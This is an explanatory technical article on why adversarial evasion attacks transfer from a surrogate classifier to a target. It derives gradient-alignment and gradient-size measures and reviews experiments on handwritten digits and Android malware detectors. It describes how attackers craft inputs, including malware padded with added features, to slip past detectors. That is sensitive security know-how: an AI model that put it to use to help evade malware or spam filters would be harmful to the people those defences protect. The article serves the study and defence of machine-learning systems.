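# Gradient alignment, gradient size and model complexity as predictors of whether evasion attacks transfer

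## What a transfer attack is and what an input gradient measures

In an evasion attack, an attacker gets a trained classifier to make a mistake by changing only the input, usually slightly. For example, a spammer might add harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through, or a malware author might pad a file with code that never runs. The surest way to find such a change is a white-box attack, which computes it on the classifier itself with full knowledge of its parameters. Many attackers lack that knowledge, but they can train their own model, called the surrogate, on similar data, compute the attack on it, and try the result on the real system, called the target. The attack transfers if the input that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

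Attacks transfer far better between some pairs of models than between others. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) traced the differences to the size of the target's input gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. They concluded that strong regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, should help defenders by making their models harder to attack and help attackers by making their surrogates more effective.

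### The attack and the attacker

Take a classifier with two labels, y = −1 for legitimate software and y = +1 for malware. It computes a score f(x) from the input features x and its parameters w, and answers +1 when the score is positive. The product y f(x) is therefore positive whenever the answer is right. Demontis and colleagues use the loss ℓ(y, x, w) = −y f(x), which rises as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer and beyond it. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that solves

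maximize ℓ(y, x′, w)

subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The second constraint bounds each feature separately. It keeps pixels within their valid range and can freeze a pixel by setting both bounds to the original value. Malware needs a stricter rule because deleting parts of a program may break it. In the experiments on Android apps, the attacker could therefore only add features.

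An attacker might know the target's training data, features, learning algorithm or trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Demontis and colleagues assume a transfer attacker who knows only the features (for images, that the inputs are pixels) and cannot query the target, even for a label. This attacker has a separate set of data, ideally from the same distribution as the target's training data.

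Papers use different names for this situation, which makes them hard to compare. Demontis and colleagues call it black-box. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls attacks with the same combination of knowledge gray-box, and reserves "black-box" for attackers who start with less and learn from the target's replies. The conference slides of Demontis and colleagues describe "black-box" as query access, although the experiments in their paper made no queries. The survey also rightly questions claims of zero knowledge, since anyone who attacks a network that sorts pictures of animals already knows roughly what data its makers used.

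The attack itself runs in four steps. The attacker first collects data. In the experiments on handwritten digits, which used the 8s and 9s from the standard MNIST collection, the target learned from 5,900 images and the surrogate from 5,900 different ones with their true labels. The attacker then trains the surrogate. The third step puts the surrogate's parameters ŵ in place of w in the problem above and climbs the surrogate's loss by projected gradient ascent:

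1. Start from the original input x and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Move along the gradient. A line search, limited to 20 trials, picks the step length that raises the loss most.
3. If the new point breaks a constraint, project it back into the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, which typically takes about a hundred rounds.

A nonlinear surrogate may have several local peaks, so for those models Demontis and colleagues also started the climb from a second point, a random example of the opposite class projected into the permitted region. Finally, the attacker submits the finished input to the target and gets no feedback for improving it.

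### The classifiers and their settings

Three of the classifiers are linear, meaning they compute f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is trained to leave a wide margin between the classes. Logistic regression turns the same kind of score into a probability, and ridge fits the score to the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores an input by its closeness to training points, using terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), so its decision boundary can curve. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, each of which applies a series of threshold tests to single features. The neural networks are small, with two hidden layers of 50 units.

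Demontis and colleagues trained each kind at two levels of complexity, with settings that gave similar test accuracy. On the digits they were:

| Learning algorithm | Setting | Higher complexity | Lower complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C | 100 | 0.01 |
| RBF SVM (γ = 0.01) | C | 100 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | C | 10 | 1 |
| Ridge | α | 1 | 10 |
| Neural network | weight decay | 0 | 0.01 |
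| Random forest (30 trees) | maximum depth | no limit | 8 |

A small C and a large α both mean strong regularization, because C multiplies the training errors in the quantity that the algorithm minimizes, while α multiplies the penalty on the weights. Weight decay behaves like α. Complexity can be compared only within a row of the table, because there is no way to convert a value of C into a tree depth. For the Android data, the networks had 200 hidden neurons, and the low-complexity settings changed to a weight decay of 0.005 and a tree depth of 59.

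Random forests served only as targets. Their output jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow.

### The input gradient

Each component of the input gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one input feature increases, with the model's parameters held fixed. Training uses a different gradient, which describes how the loss changes with the parameters while the data stays fixed.

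For a linear classifier with loss −y(w·x + b), the input gradient is −y w, which is the weight vector with its sign flipped for positive examples. It does not depend on x. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on malicious PDF files in which the features were keyword counts and the attacker could only add keywords. Because the gradient of a linear SVM is constant, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, and would move to the next only on reaching a cap. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

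In a nonlinear model, the gradient depends on where the input lies. For an RBF SVM, it is a weighted sum of the directions to and from training points, and nearby points contribute most. For a network with a sigmoid output g, it contains the factor g(1 − g), which is almost zero wherever the network is confident. Biggio and colleagues found their networks much harder to evade than their SVMs because the search started where the gradient was almost zero and stopped. When they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, it evaded the networks considerably more often, which shows that a tiny input gradient can stall an attack on a model that is still easy to fool.

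The damage an attacker can do with a given input gradient depends on the norm that limits the change. An ℓ₂ budget caps the Euclidean length of the change. An ℓ∞ budget caps the largest change to any one feature, so the attacker can change all of them at once. An ℓ₁ budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, which favours concentrating the change on a few features. Demontis and colleagues used ℓ₂ budgets up to 5 for the digits and ℓ₁ budgets up to 30 for the Android apps, whose features are binary, so the attacker could add up to 30 features.

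Suppose a linear classifier has weights (3, −4), the true label is +1 and ε = 1. The input gradient is (−3, 4). Under an ℓ₂ budget the best move follows the gradient, (−0.6, 0.8), and raises the loss by 5. With an ℓ∞ budget the best move is (−1, 1), for a rise of 7. An ℓ₁ budget makes it best to put everything on the second feature, (0, 1), for a rise of 4. Those three numbers are the ℓ₂, ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient. In general, for a change δ and a gradient g,

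the maximum of δ·g over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. ℓ₂ is its own dual, and ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Using gradient size as a sign of vulnerability requires measuring it in the dual of the attacker's norm. The formula is exact for linear models without feature bounds and approximate for nonlinear models.

### What counts as success

The most common measure of transfer is the target's error rate on the attacked inputs, usually plotted against ε. For malware, the counterpart is the evasion rate, the share of malicious samples that pass as legitimate when the detector's threshold is set to wrongly flag only 0.5% of legitimate apps. Defenders care about the error rate, but it reflects both how well the attack transfers and how fragile the target is. A fragile target will have a high error rate under attack from almost any surrogate.

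Dividing the transfer error by the white-box error on the same target, at the same budget, largely removes that fragility. A ratio near 1 means that attacks crafted on the surrogate work about as well as attacks crafted on the target itself. The ratio can exceed 1 because a white-box search may get stuck at a poor local maximum that a smoother surrogate lets the attacker avoid.

Later theoretical work defines transfer separately for each input. In *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that resist transfer, an untargeted attack transfers on an input only if both models labelled it correctly before the attack and both mislabel it afterwards. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) also requires the two models to give the same wrong label.

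The choice of measure changes the result. If a target mislabels 3% of clean images, 40% after a transfer attack and 80% after a white-box attack, the transfer error is 40% and the ratio of transfer error to white-box error is 0.5. If the original 3% stay wrong, the input-by-input count is at most 37%. It is lower still if, on some of those images, the surrogate was already wrong or the attack failed to fool it.

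### Why confident attacks transfer better

The optimization problem above uses the whole budget to make the surrogate as wrong as possible, so it yields a maximum-confidence attack. A minimum-distance attack is the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. It is useful for measuring how close the nearest mistake is, but it is a poor choice for transfer. The target's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so the target may still correctly classify an input that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary. Biggio and colleagues had a similar worry even about a known classifier, because its owner could undo such a narrow crossing by shifting the decision threshold slightly.

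The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) falls between these designs. It minimizes distance, but searches until the chosen wrong class leads every other class by a confidence parameter κ in the network's raw scores. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) varied κ on MNIST, transferring attacks from an undefended network to one trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to blunt such attacks. With small κ, hardly any attacks transferred. At κ = 50, nearly 98% did in the average case, and beyond 50 the rate fell again because the search began to fail even on the undefended network. The experiment covers only one dataset and one defended target, but the pattern fits the geometry. It also shows an advantage of fixing the budget ε, as Demontis and colleagues do, because the attacker then takes whatever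 confidence ε allows and never has to set a level the search can't reach.

### The question before 2019

Demontis and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with the first evasion attacks through a surrogate. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained the surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and the attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks made with perfect knowledge of the target. The attacker could query the target for labels for the 100 files, but using the true labels gave similar results. Also in 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported transfer between networks with different numbers of layers and between networks trained on disjoint data.

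Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the study of transfer to five learning algorithms on MNIST. More than 94% of attacks transferred between logistic regressions trained on different data, but as few as 49% transferred between some pairs of neural networks. Transfer rates varied even more across algorithms. Decision trees mislabelled between 47% and 89% of the inputs built against other kinds of model, and a neural network mislabelled between 1% and 38%. Some of this variation may arise because the attacks built on trees changed the images far less than the others did. Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using surrogates trained on 800 queries each, and reached error rates of 96% and 89%. In those attacks, the attacker could query the target and change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from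 0 to 1.

None of this explained why some pairs of models shared mistakes and others did not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered the best early guess, which was that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, and a linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the same data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of 3s and 7s. Linear models with similar weights have similar input gradients, so the guess was a useful start. But the 2014 paper concedes that its explanation does not cover every mistake that transfers, and it offers no measure that an attacker could use to rank surrogates or a defender could use to rank targets.

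## How transfer success splits into gradient size and gradient alignment

To rank surrogates and targets, Demontis and colleagues needed a finer measure of transfer than success or failure. They used the target's loss on the attacked input. If δ̂ is the change that the attacker computes on the surrogate, and w holds the target's parameters, transfer is

T = ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w).

With the loss −y f(x), T is negative when the target classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. Unlike an error rate, T distinguishes an attack that nearly succeeds from one that falls far short. We can also use gradients to predict T before running an attack.

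### From the target's loss to ε·S·R

Call the target's input gradient g and the surrogate's ĝ, both taken at the original input x. For a small change, the target's loss stays close to its tangent:

T ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ̂·g.

The first term is the loss before the attack, so the attack itself raises the loss by Δℓ ≈ δ̂·g.

The attacker wants this product to be large but doesn't know g. The best available substitute is to maximize δ·ĝ, which uses the surrogate's gradient instead. Under an ℓ₂ budget, that means spending the whole budget in the direction of ĝ:

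δ̂ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂.

Putting this into the expression for Δℓ, then multiplying and dividing by ‖g‖₂, gives

Δℓ ≈ ε (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂) = ε·S·R.

Here S = ‖g‖₂ is the gradient size of the target, and R = (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂) is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient ĝ and the target's gradient g. Since R is at most 1, the rise is at most ε·S. A white-box attack reaches this maximum because its surrogate is the target, so ĝ = g. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box rise that a transfer attack achieves.

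The result doesn't depend on the length of the surrogate's gradient. A surrogate with tiny gradients works as well as one with huge gradients, provided that they point the same way and the attacker can still compute them accurately. The result does depend on the length of the target's gradient, so transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction even though R is the same in both. Suppose R = 0.6 and ε = 1, and model A has S = 5 while model B has S = 1. An attack built on B raises A's loss by 3, and an attack built on A raises B's loss by only 0.6. That alone doesn't make A easier to fool, since multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a constant multiplies S without changing its answers.

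Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, had already derived the white-box half of this result for any norm. They also pointed out that the effects of the different features add up in such an attack but mostly cancel in random noise. Random noise therefore gives a baseline for R. In a space of 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036, with any given gradient, positive or negative. Even with R = 0.3, a surrogate's attack raises the target's loss about eight times as much as random noise of the same length typically changes it.

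S and R are defined for a single input, but Demontis and colleagues averaged each of them over many inputs. The product of the two averages equals the average rise per unit of budget only when S and R are uncorrelated across inputs. For example, if one input has S = 9 and R = 0.1 and another has S = 1 and R = 0.9, the rise is 0.9 on both, but the averages of S and R are 5 and 0.5, which multiply to 2.5.

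### An example with two features

Let the target be a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and no bias, and let the input be (1, 0.5) with true label +1. Its score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. The weight vector has length 5, so the input is a distance of 5/5 = 1 from the decision boundary, and S = 5.

The surrogate has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the second feature. The alignment is

R = (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (1 × 5) = 0.6.

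An attack on this surrogate lowers the first feature and leaves the second alone, which takes the target's score down to 5 − 3ε. A white-box attack moves in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) and takes the score down to 5 − 5ε. At ε = 1.5 the results are:

| Attack at ε = 1.5 | Attacked input | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on the surrogate | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
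| Computed on the target | (0.1, −0.7) | 0.1 | −2.5 |

The transfer attack fools the surrogate and fails on the target. It needs a budget above 5/3, or about 1.67, whereas the white-box attack needs anything above 1. The same arithmetic works for any pair of linear models with positive R and no limits on individual features:

budget needed for transfer = distance to the target's boundary / R.

At R = 0.9, the attacker needs 11% more budget than a white-box attacker. At R = 0.3 they need 3.3 times the white-box budget, and at R = 0.1 they need ten times. If R is zero or negative, no budget is enough, because moving along the surrogate's gradient either leaves the target's score unchanged or moves it further toward the correct answer.

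For linear models, R is the same at every input, so the rule implies that a transfer attack with budget ε causes exactly the errors that a white-box attack would cause with budget εR. The curve of transfer error against budget is therefore the white-box curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 1/R.

At a fixed budget, how far the transfer error falls below the white-box error depends on the inputs' distances to the boundary. Suppose the target labels every input correctly before the attack, these distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and R = 0.6. At ε = 1 the white-box error is 50% and the transfer error 30%, a ratio of 0.6. At ε = 3 the errors are 100% and 90%, a ratio of 0.9. If every input instead lay at distance exactly 1, a budget of 1.5 would give 100% white-box error and no transfer error. Demontis and colleagues compared R with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error,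 and said their derivation suggests this comparison. But the derivation predicts the ratio of the two increases in loss. The ratio of error rates should usually rise with R, though it need not equal R.

### The matching ratios for ℓ∞ and ℓ₁

Demontis and colleagues define R for the ℓ₂ norm and note that the definition changes slightly for other norms. The same substitution gives those definitions.

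Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient, so δ̂ = ε·sign(ĝ). The white-box ceiling is ε‖g‖₁, and the fraction that transfers is

R∞ = sign(ĝ)·g / ‖g‖₁.

If none of the surrogate's gradient components is zero, this ratio depends on their signs but not their sizes. To calculate it, one sums the absolute values of the target's gradient components over the features where the two gradients have the same sign, subtracts the sum over the features where the signs differ, and divides the result by the sum over all features.

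Under an ℓ₁ budget, the attacker spends everything on the one feature k where the surrogate's gradient is largest in absolute value. The ceiling is ε‖g‖∞, and the fraction is

R₁ = sign(ĝₖ) gₖ / ‖g‖∞.

Transfer here depends only on whether the feature selected using the surrogate is also important to the target, and whether the surrogate gives the correct sign for it. For linear models, the budget is the distance to the boundary divided by any of these ratios, with both distance and ratio taken in the attacker's norm.

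The cosine can be a poor guide to the other two ratios. Keep the target with weights (3, 4) and change the surrogate's weight on the second feature slightly:

| Surrogate weights | ℓ₂ ratio (cosine) | ℓ∞ ratio | ℓ₁ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.75 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the first surrogate works as well as the target itself and the second is useless, although their cosines are not far apart. A single sign matters less with hundreds of features, but many small weights with unreliable signs could together have a similar effect. Demontis and colleagues reported the cosine for both their digit and Android experiments, even though the Android attacks had an ℓ₁ budget.

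The white-box ceilings also have to be interpreted carefully, because a budget of 1 allows different perturbations in each norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling the budget by d^(1/p), where d is the number of features. For a 784-pixel digit, a budget of 0.1 per pixel under ℓ∞ then corresponds to 2.8 under ℓ₂ and 78.4 under ℓ₁.

Later papers have kept the cosine with small changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) averages it over clean images. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a defence that passes inputs through different filters, uses the squared cosine even though it limits the attacker's change in ℓ∞. Squaring discards the sign, so cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 both become 0.36, although an attack with a cosine of 0.6 raises the other model's loss and one with −0.6 lowers it.

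*TRS* has a better reason to discard the sign. Its training method penalizes similarity between models. Penalizing the plain cosine would reward gradients that point in opposite directions, and so models that contradict each other, while penalizing its absolute value pushes the gradients towards a right angle. That makes sense for training a group of models, but anyone predicting whether a particular attack will transfer should keep the sign.

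### Loss variability rests on a different argument

The last of the three measures, loss variability, describes how much the surrogate's loss at a point changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on other samples of the same data:

V(x, y) = E[ℓ(y, x, ŵ)²] − (E[ℓ(y, x, ŵ)])².

The averages are over the training sets, each of which produces its own parameters ŵ. If three retrained surrogates have losses of −2, −1 and 0 at the same input, the mean is −1, the mean square is 5/3, and V = 5/3 − 1 ≈ 0.67. Demontis and colleagues used ten training sets to estimate V for the digits.

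V does not come from the linearization, because the product ε·S·R describes only one surrogate and one target, not other surrogates the attacker might have trained. Demontis and colleagues introduced V through a separate argument about how the attack searches. The attacker climbs the surrogate's loss and stops at a local peak. If the loss is bumpy and the bumps depend on which examples were in the training set, that peak may be an accident of the attacker's sample. The target, trained on another sample, may have no peak there, and then the attack fails.

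Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of the loss along a single feature. The attack on a complex surrogate stops at a small nearby bump, and the resulting input fails to fool even the same kind of complex classifier trained on other data. The attack on a simple surrogate climbs a broad slope and produces an input that fools both a simple target and a complex one. The drawing clarifies the idea but contains no measurements.

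The argument is plausible for RBF SVMs and neural networks, but it can't apply to linear surrogates. A linear function over an ℓ₂ ball has one maximum, at the edge of the ball in the direction of the gradient, and bounding the features doesn't create worse local maxima. If instability from retraining hurts a linear surrogate's transfer, it must do so by changing the direction of the weight vector or which weights are largest, and the alignment ratios already capture that.

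V is also an indirect measure of whether retraining moves the surrogate's peaks. If retraining only added a different constant to the surrogate's score each time, V could be large, yet every version would have the same gradients and peaks and would produce the same attack. A high V therefore suggests that the peaks may move, but the attacker would have to compare the attacks themselves to check.

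The three measures differ in what someone needs in order to compute them, and in which comparisons they allow:

| Measure | Formula at one input | Models needed | Comparison across learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, S | ‖g‖_q, with q dual to the attacker's norm | Target | No |
| Gradient alignment, R | Cosine of the angle between ĝ and g | Surrogate and target | Yes |
| Loss variability, V | Variance of the surrogate's loss over training sets | Several retrained surrogates | No |

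The restrictions in the last column come from Demontis and colleagues. A network with a smaller S than an SVM is not necessarily safer, but an attacker who could measure R for both as surrogates would have good reason to choose the one with the higher R.

### How far the approximation can be wrong

The linearization is exact for a linear target. For a curved one, the error depends on smoothness. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, so β = 0 means that the loss is linear in the input. Somewhere along the straight line from x to x + δ, after a fraction t of the way, the gradient can differ from its starting value by at most βt‖δ‖. Adding up the effect of those differences over the whole line gives a total error of at most (β/2)‖δ‖², a standard result that *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves in this way. Since the attacker's change has length at most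 ε,

ε·S·R − βε²/2 ≤ Δℓ ≤ ε·S·R + βε²/2.

The predicted rise in loss grows in proportion to ε, and the possible error in proportion to ε². If S = 5, R = 0.6 and β = 2, the predicted rise at ε = 1 is 3, with a possible error of 1 in either direction. At ε = 3, the predicted rise and the possible error are both 9, so the bound no longer guarantees that the attack raises the loss. For any positive R, the guarantee ends at ε = 2SR/β. *TRS* uses the same remainder for surrogate and target to bound the probability that an attack transfers. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) splits the upper bound into separate smoothness and gradient-size terms for each model.

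Demontis and colleagues note that regularization can make the approximation more accurate. In an RBF SVM, each training point adds a term αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) to the score, with a plus or minus sign for its class, and the regularization parameter C caps every αᵢ. The curvature of each term is at most 2γαᵢ, so β is at most 2γ times the sum of the αᵢ. Lowering C therefore lowers the largest curvature the model can have, though not necessarily by the same factor, because more training points may have nonzero αᵢ.

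The bound gives no guarantee for the neural networks in the same experiments because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The network's score is made of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where they meet, so no finite β can bound how fast the gradient changes. The linearization of the loss −y f(x) is exact while the attack stays on one piece. When the attack crosses into another piece, the error depends on how much the gradient changes at the boundary.

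The worst case may be rare. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms could dominate for changes of realistic size, but their experiments strongly suggested that the first-order term dominates in practice. They found that average gradient size was closely related to vulnerability, and that penalizing large gradients during training helped even against multi-step attacks. These results are good support for the white-box ceiling ε·S but provide little evidence about R, because the experiments examined networks' own gradients, not transfer between pairs of networks.

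Curvature can also let a transfer attack exceed its supposed limit, the white-box result, when a smoother surrogate leads the search to a better maximum. Demontis and colleagues found some ratios of transfer error to white-box error above 1 in their experiments on poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. A linear approximation at the starting point cannot represent this effect.

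### Feature limits and attacks of many steps

The derivation also leaves out the lower and upper limits on each feature. In the earlier example, where the target has weights (3, 4), suppose that the first feature cannot fall below −0.5. The surrogate's attack reaches this limit at ε = 1.5, when the target's score is still 0.5. The rule predicts success just above ε = 1.67, but a larger budget doesn't help because the surrogate's attack does not change the second feature. The white-box attack at ε = 1.5 succeeds without reaching the limit.

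Such limits matter most for the Android apps, where the attacker can add each feature only once. Suppose three missing features would raise a linear target's loss by 5, 2 and 1. With an ℓ₁ budget of 3, the unrestricted formula puts the whole budget on the first feature and gives a rise of 3 × 5 = 15, but the real maximum is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. An attacker who can only add features also can't use those the app already contains, or benefit from those that would make it look more malicious. Both kinds still count in S and R if the calculation covers the whole gradient. Restricting both gradients to the features the attacker can usefully change would give a fairer comparison, although the best set of additions would still depend on the budget.

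The attack Demontis and colleagues ran recomputes the surrogate's gradient at every step, whereas the derivation uses it only once. This makes no difference on a linear surrogate with only an ℓ₂ budget, because the gradient's direction never changes, but on a nonlinear surrogate the initial R describes only the start of the attack's path.

A surrogate gradient that turns during the attack can help or hurt the attacker. In the two-feature example, a curved surrogate's gradient might first point along (−1, 0), as before, and then turn to (−0.6, −0.8), the target's own direction, after the attack has moved 0.75. If the attack then moves another 0.75, the target's score falls by 2.25 in the first half of the path and 3.75 in the second, ending at −1. The attack succeeds with a total change of length 1.34, even though R was 0.6 at the start and the linear rule required more than 1.67. If the gradient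 had instead turned to (−0.8, 0.6), at a right angle to the target's, the second half would not have changed the target's score, which would have stayed at 2.75.

For nonlinear surrogates, the search also starts from a second point. If the second start gives the better attack, the path need not begin at x, and the gradients at x may have little to do with the change the attacker submits.

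## Gradient alignment between surrogate and target: measurements and limits

If R is the fraction of the white-box rise in loss that a transfer attack achieves, then measuring R should show which surrogates will work against a given target before anyone runs an attack. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and Android apps. Ranking surrogates by R worked very well on the digits and less well on the apps. Other experiments, with larger changes to the input, found substantial transfer between models whose gradients were at right angles or even pointed in opposite directions.

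### The digit and malware experiments

In each run on the digits, Demontis and colleagues trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images each and attacked 1,000 test images from both classes. They scaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ₂ budget of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or change 100 pixels by 0.1 each. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

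Each algorithm except the random forest was used to train two surrogates, one at each level of complexity, for a total of ten. The targets were the same ten kinds of model plus the two random forests. A second set of surrogates was trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data, but the results below are for surrogates trained on all 5,900 images.

The Android apps came from Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Drebin describes each app by about a million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the suspicious web addresses in its code. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 features whose frequency differed most between malicious and legitimate apps, which lowered the detection rate by about 2%. They used 30,000 apps for training and 66,944 for testing.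 They then attacked 1,000 malicious apps from the test set and measured the evasion rate at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

Demontis and colleagues averaged R over the unmodified test points for each of the 100 pairs formed by ten surrogates and ten targets. These pairs exclude the random forests, which have no useful gradient, although attacks did transfer to them. On the digits, at ε = 1, attacks from every surrogate raised the forests' error from 2% to between 43% and 54%.

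### How well R predicted transfer

Demontis and colleagues compared R with two other quantities. One was the correlation between the change computed on the surrogate and the change computed on the target for the same input. The other was the ratio of transfer error to white-box error. All four comparisons had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ in a permutation test:

| Data | R compared with | Budget | Pearson | Kendall |
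|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Correlation between the two changes | 5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Digits | Ratio of transfer to white-box error | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Android apps | Correlation between the two changes | 30 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Android apps | Ratio of transfer to white-box error | 5 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Kendall coefficient measures how often two quantities put cases in the same order. Ignoring ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.72 means that when two pairs of models are compared, the pair with the higher R also has the higher error ratio 86% of the time. For a coefficient of 0.48, the figure is 74%. The tiny p-values overstate the evidence, because the 100 pairs share only twenty models and so are not independent.

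The 0.99 correlation is the least informative of these results. Six of the ten kinds of model are linear, and an ℓ₂ attack on a linear model moves along its gradient until it reaches a pixel limit. So for the 36 of 100 pairs where both models are linear, R and the correlation between the changes measure nearly the same thing. The error ratio is a better test because it depends on the target's output on the attacked input.

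An attacker usually faces one target and has to choose a surrogate, so the most useful comparison keeps the target fixed. The published digit results strongly support R in this comparison. When the target is the high-complexity linear SVM and ε = 1, ranking the ten surrogates by R gives the same order as ranking them by transfer error, apart from ties. The low-complexity linear SVM ranks first, with R = 0.32 and a transfer error of 28%, and high-complexity ridge ranks last, with R = 0.12 and 8%. R also orders the surrogates correctly when the target is the low-complexity linear SVM. When the target is the high-complexity neural network, the only reversal is among three surrogates whose R values differ by 0.02.

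The same results allow a check of the earlier rule for linear models, by which two attacks with equal εR should do equal damage to the same target, even if one has a much larger budget. With the low-complexity linear SVM as the target, the rule does well in two of these three comparisons:

| Surrogate | R | ε | εR | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM, high complexity | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 10% |
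| Linear SVM, high complexity | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 | 11% |
| Logistic regression, low complexity | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 | 41% |
| Ridge, high complexity | 0.26 | 5 | 1.30 | 56% |
| Linear SVM, low complexity | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 | 70% |
| Linear SVM, high complexity | 0.35 | 5 | 1.75 | 72% |

The pixel limits may explain the gap between 41% and 56%, because they interfere more with larger changes. Even so, the table shows that a poorly aligned surrogate can match a well-aligned one if the attacker has two and a half times the budget.

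### High alignment with a target that is hard to fool

If a white-box attack on a target does little damage, a surrogate with excellent alignment does little damage too. The low-complexity linear SVM, used as a surrogate at ε = 1, shows how misleading R can be when the target changes:

| Target | R | Transfer error | White-box error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, high complexity | 0.32 | 28% | 96% | 0.29 |
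| Logistic regression, low complexity | 0.63 | 22% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Neural network, low complexity | 0.79 | 14% | 21% | 0.67 |
| RBF SVM, low complexity | 0.83 | 7% | 10% | 0.70 |

Across these four systems, the transfer error falls as R and the ratio rise, so ranking the systems from highest to lowest R would list them from least to most exposed. Demontis and colleagues call R a relative measure because transfer also depends on the target's own vulnerability, which they link to its gradient size.

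### Why R did worse on the Android apps

One reason for the weaker result is the error ratio itself. The detectors missed between 5% and 13% of the malware before any attack, and these misses count in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, the low-complexity RBF SVM missed 8% before the attack and 17% under a white-box attack with five added features. Attacks built on high-complexity ridge, with R = 0.04, did not raise its miss rate, which was 7%, yet the ratio is 7/17, or 0.41. Subtracting the original misses from both rates would have given a ratio of about zero, consistent with the low R.

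The ranking of surrogates was also less reliable. Against the high-complexity linear SVM, low-complexity ridge had the highest R (0.44), but only 53% of its attacks evaded detection, compared with 70% for low-complexity logistic regression (R = 0.36). Samples that the target misses even without an attack can't explain this difference, because the target is the same in both cases. A likely cause is that the cosine is the wrong ratio for an attack with an ℓ₁ budget.

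The value of 0.44 also depended heavily on which copies of the models Demontis and colleagues compared. When they reversed the roles, making the high-complexity linear SVM the surrogate and low-complexity ridge the target, R was only 0.10. Swapping two gradients doesn't change their cosine, and for two linear models R is the same at every input, so the difference must come from the weights the models learned from different training samples. On the digits, the two values for this pair were 0.22 and 0.25.

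### What an average over inputs hides

For nonlinear models, R can vary from one input to the next, so its average may not show which surrogate is better. Suppose every input is at distance 1 from the target's boundary, and the target is close enough to linear that an attack succeeds when ε > 1/R. Surrogate A has R = 0.5 on every input, while surrogate B has R = 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, so both average 0.5.

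The success rate of A's attacks rises from 0% at ε = 1.5 to 100% at ε = 2.5, while B's is 50% at both. An attacker who needs only one malicious file to get through would prefer B when the budget is small. Someone choosing between A and B should compare the share of inputs on which R is high enough for the budget. For a linear target, this means R is greater than the distance to the boundary divided by ε.

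### Networks trained to have chosen angles

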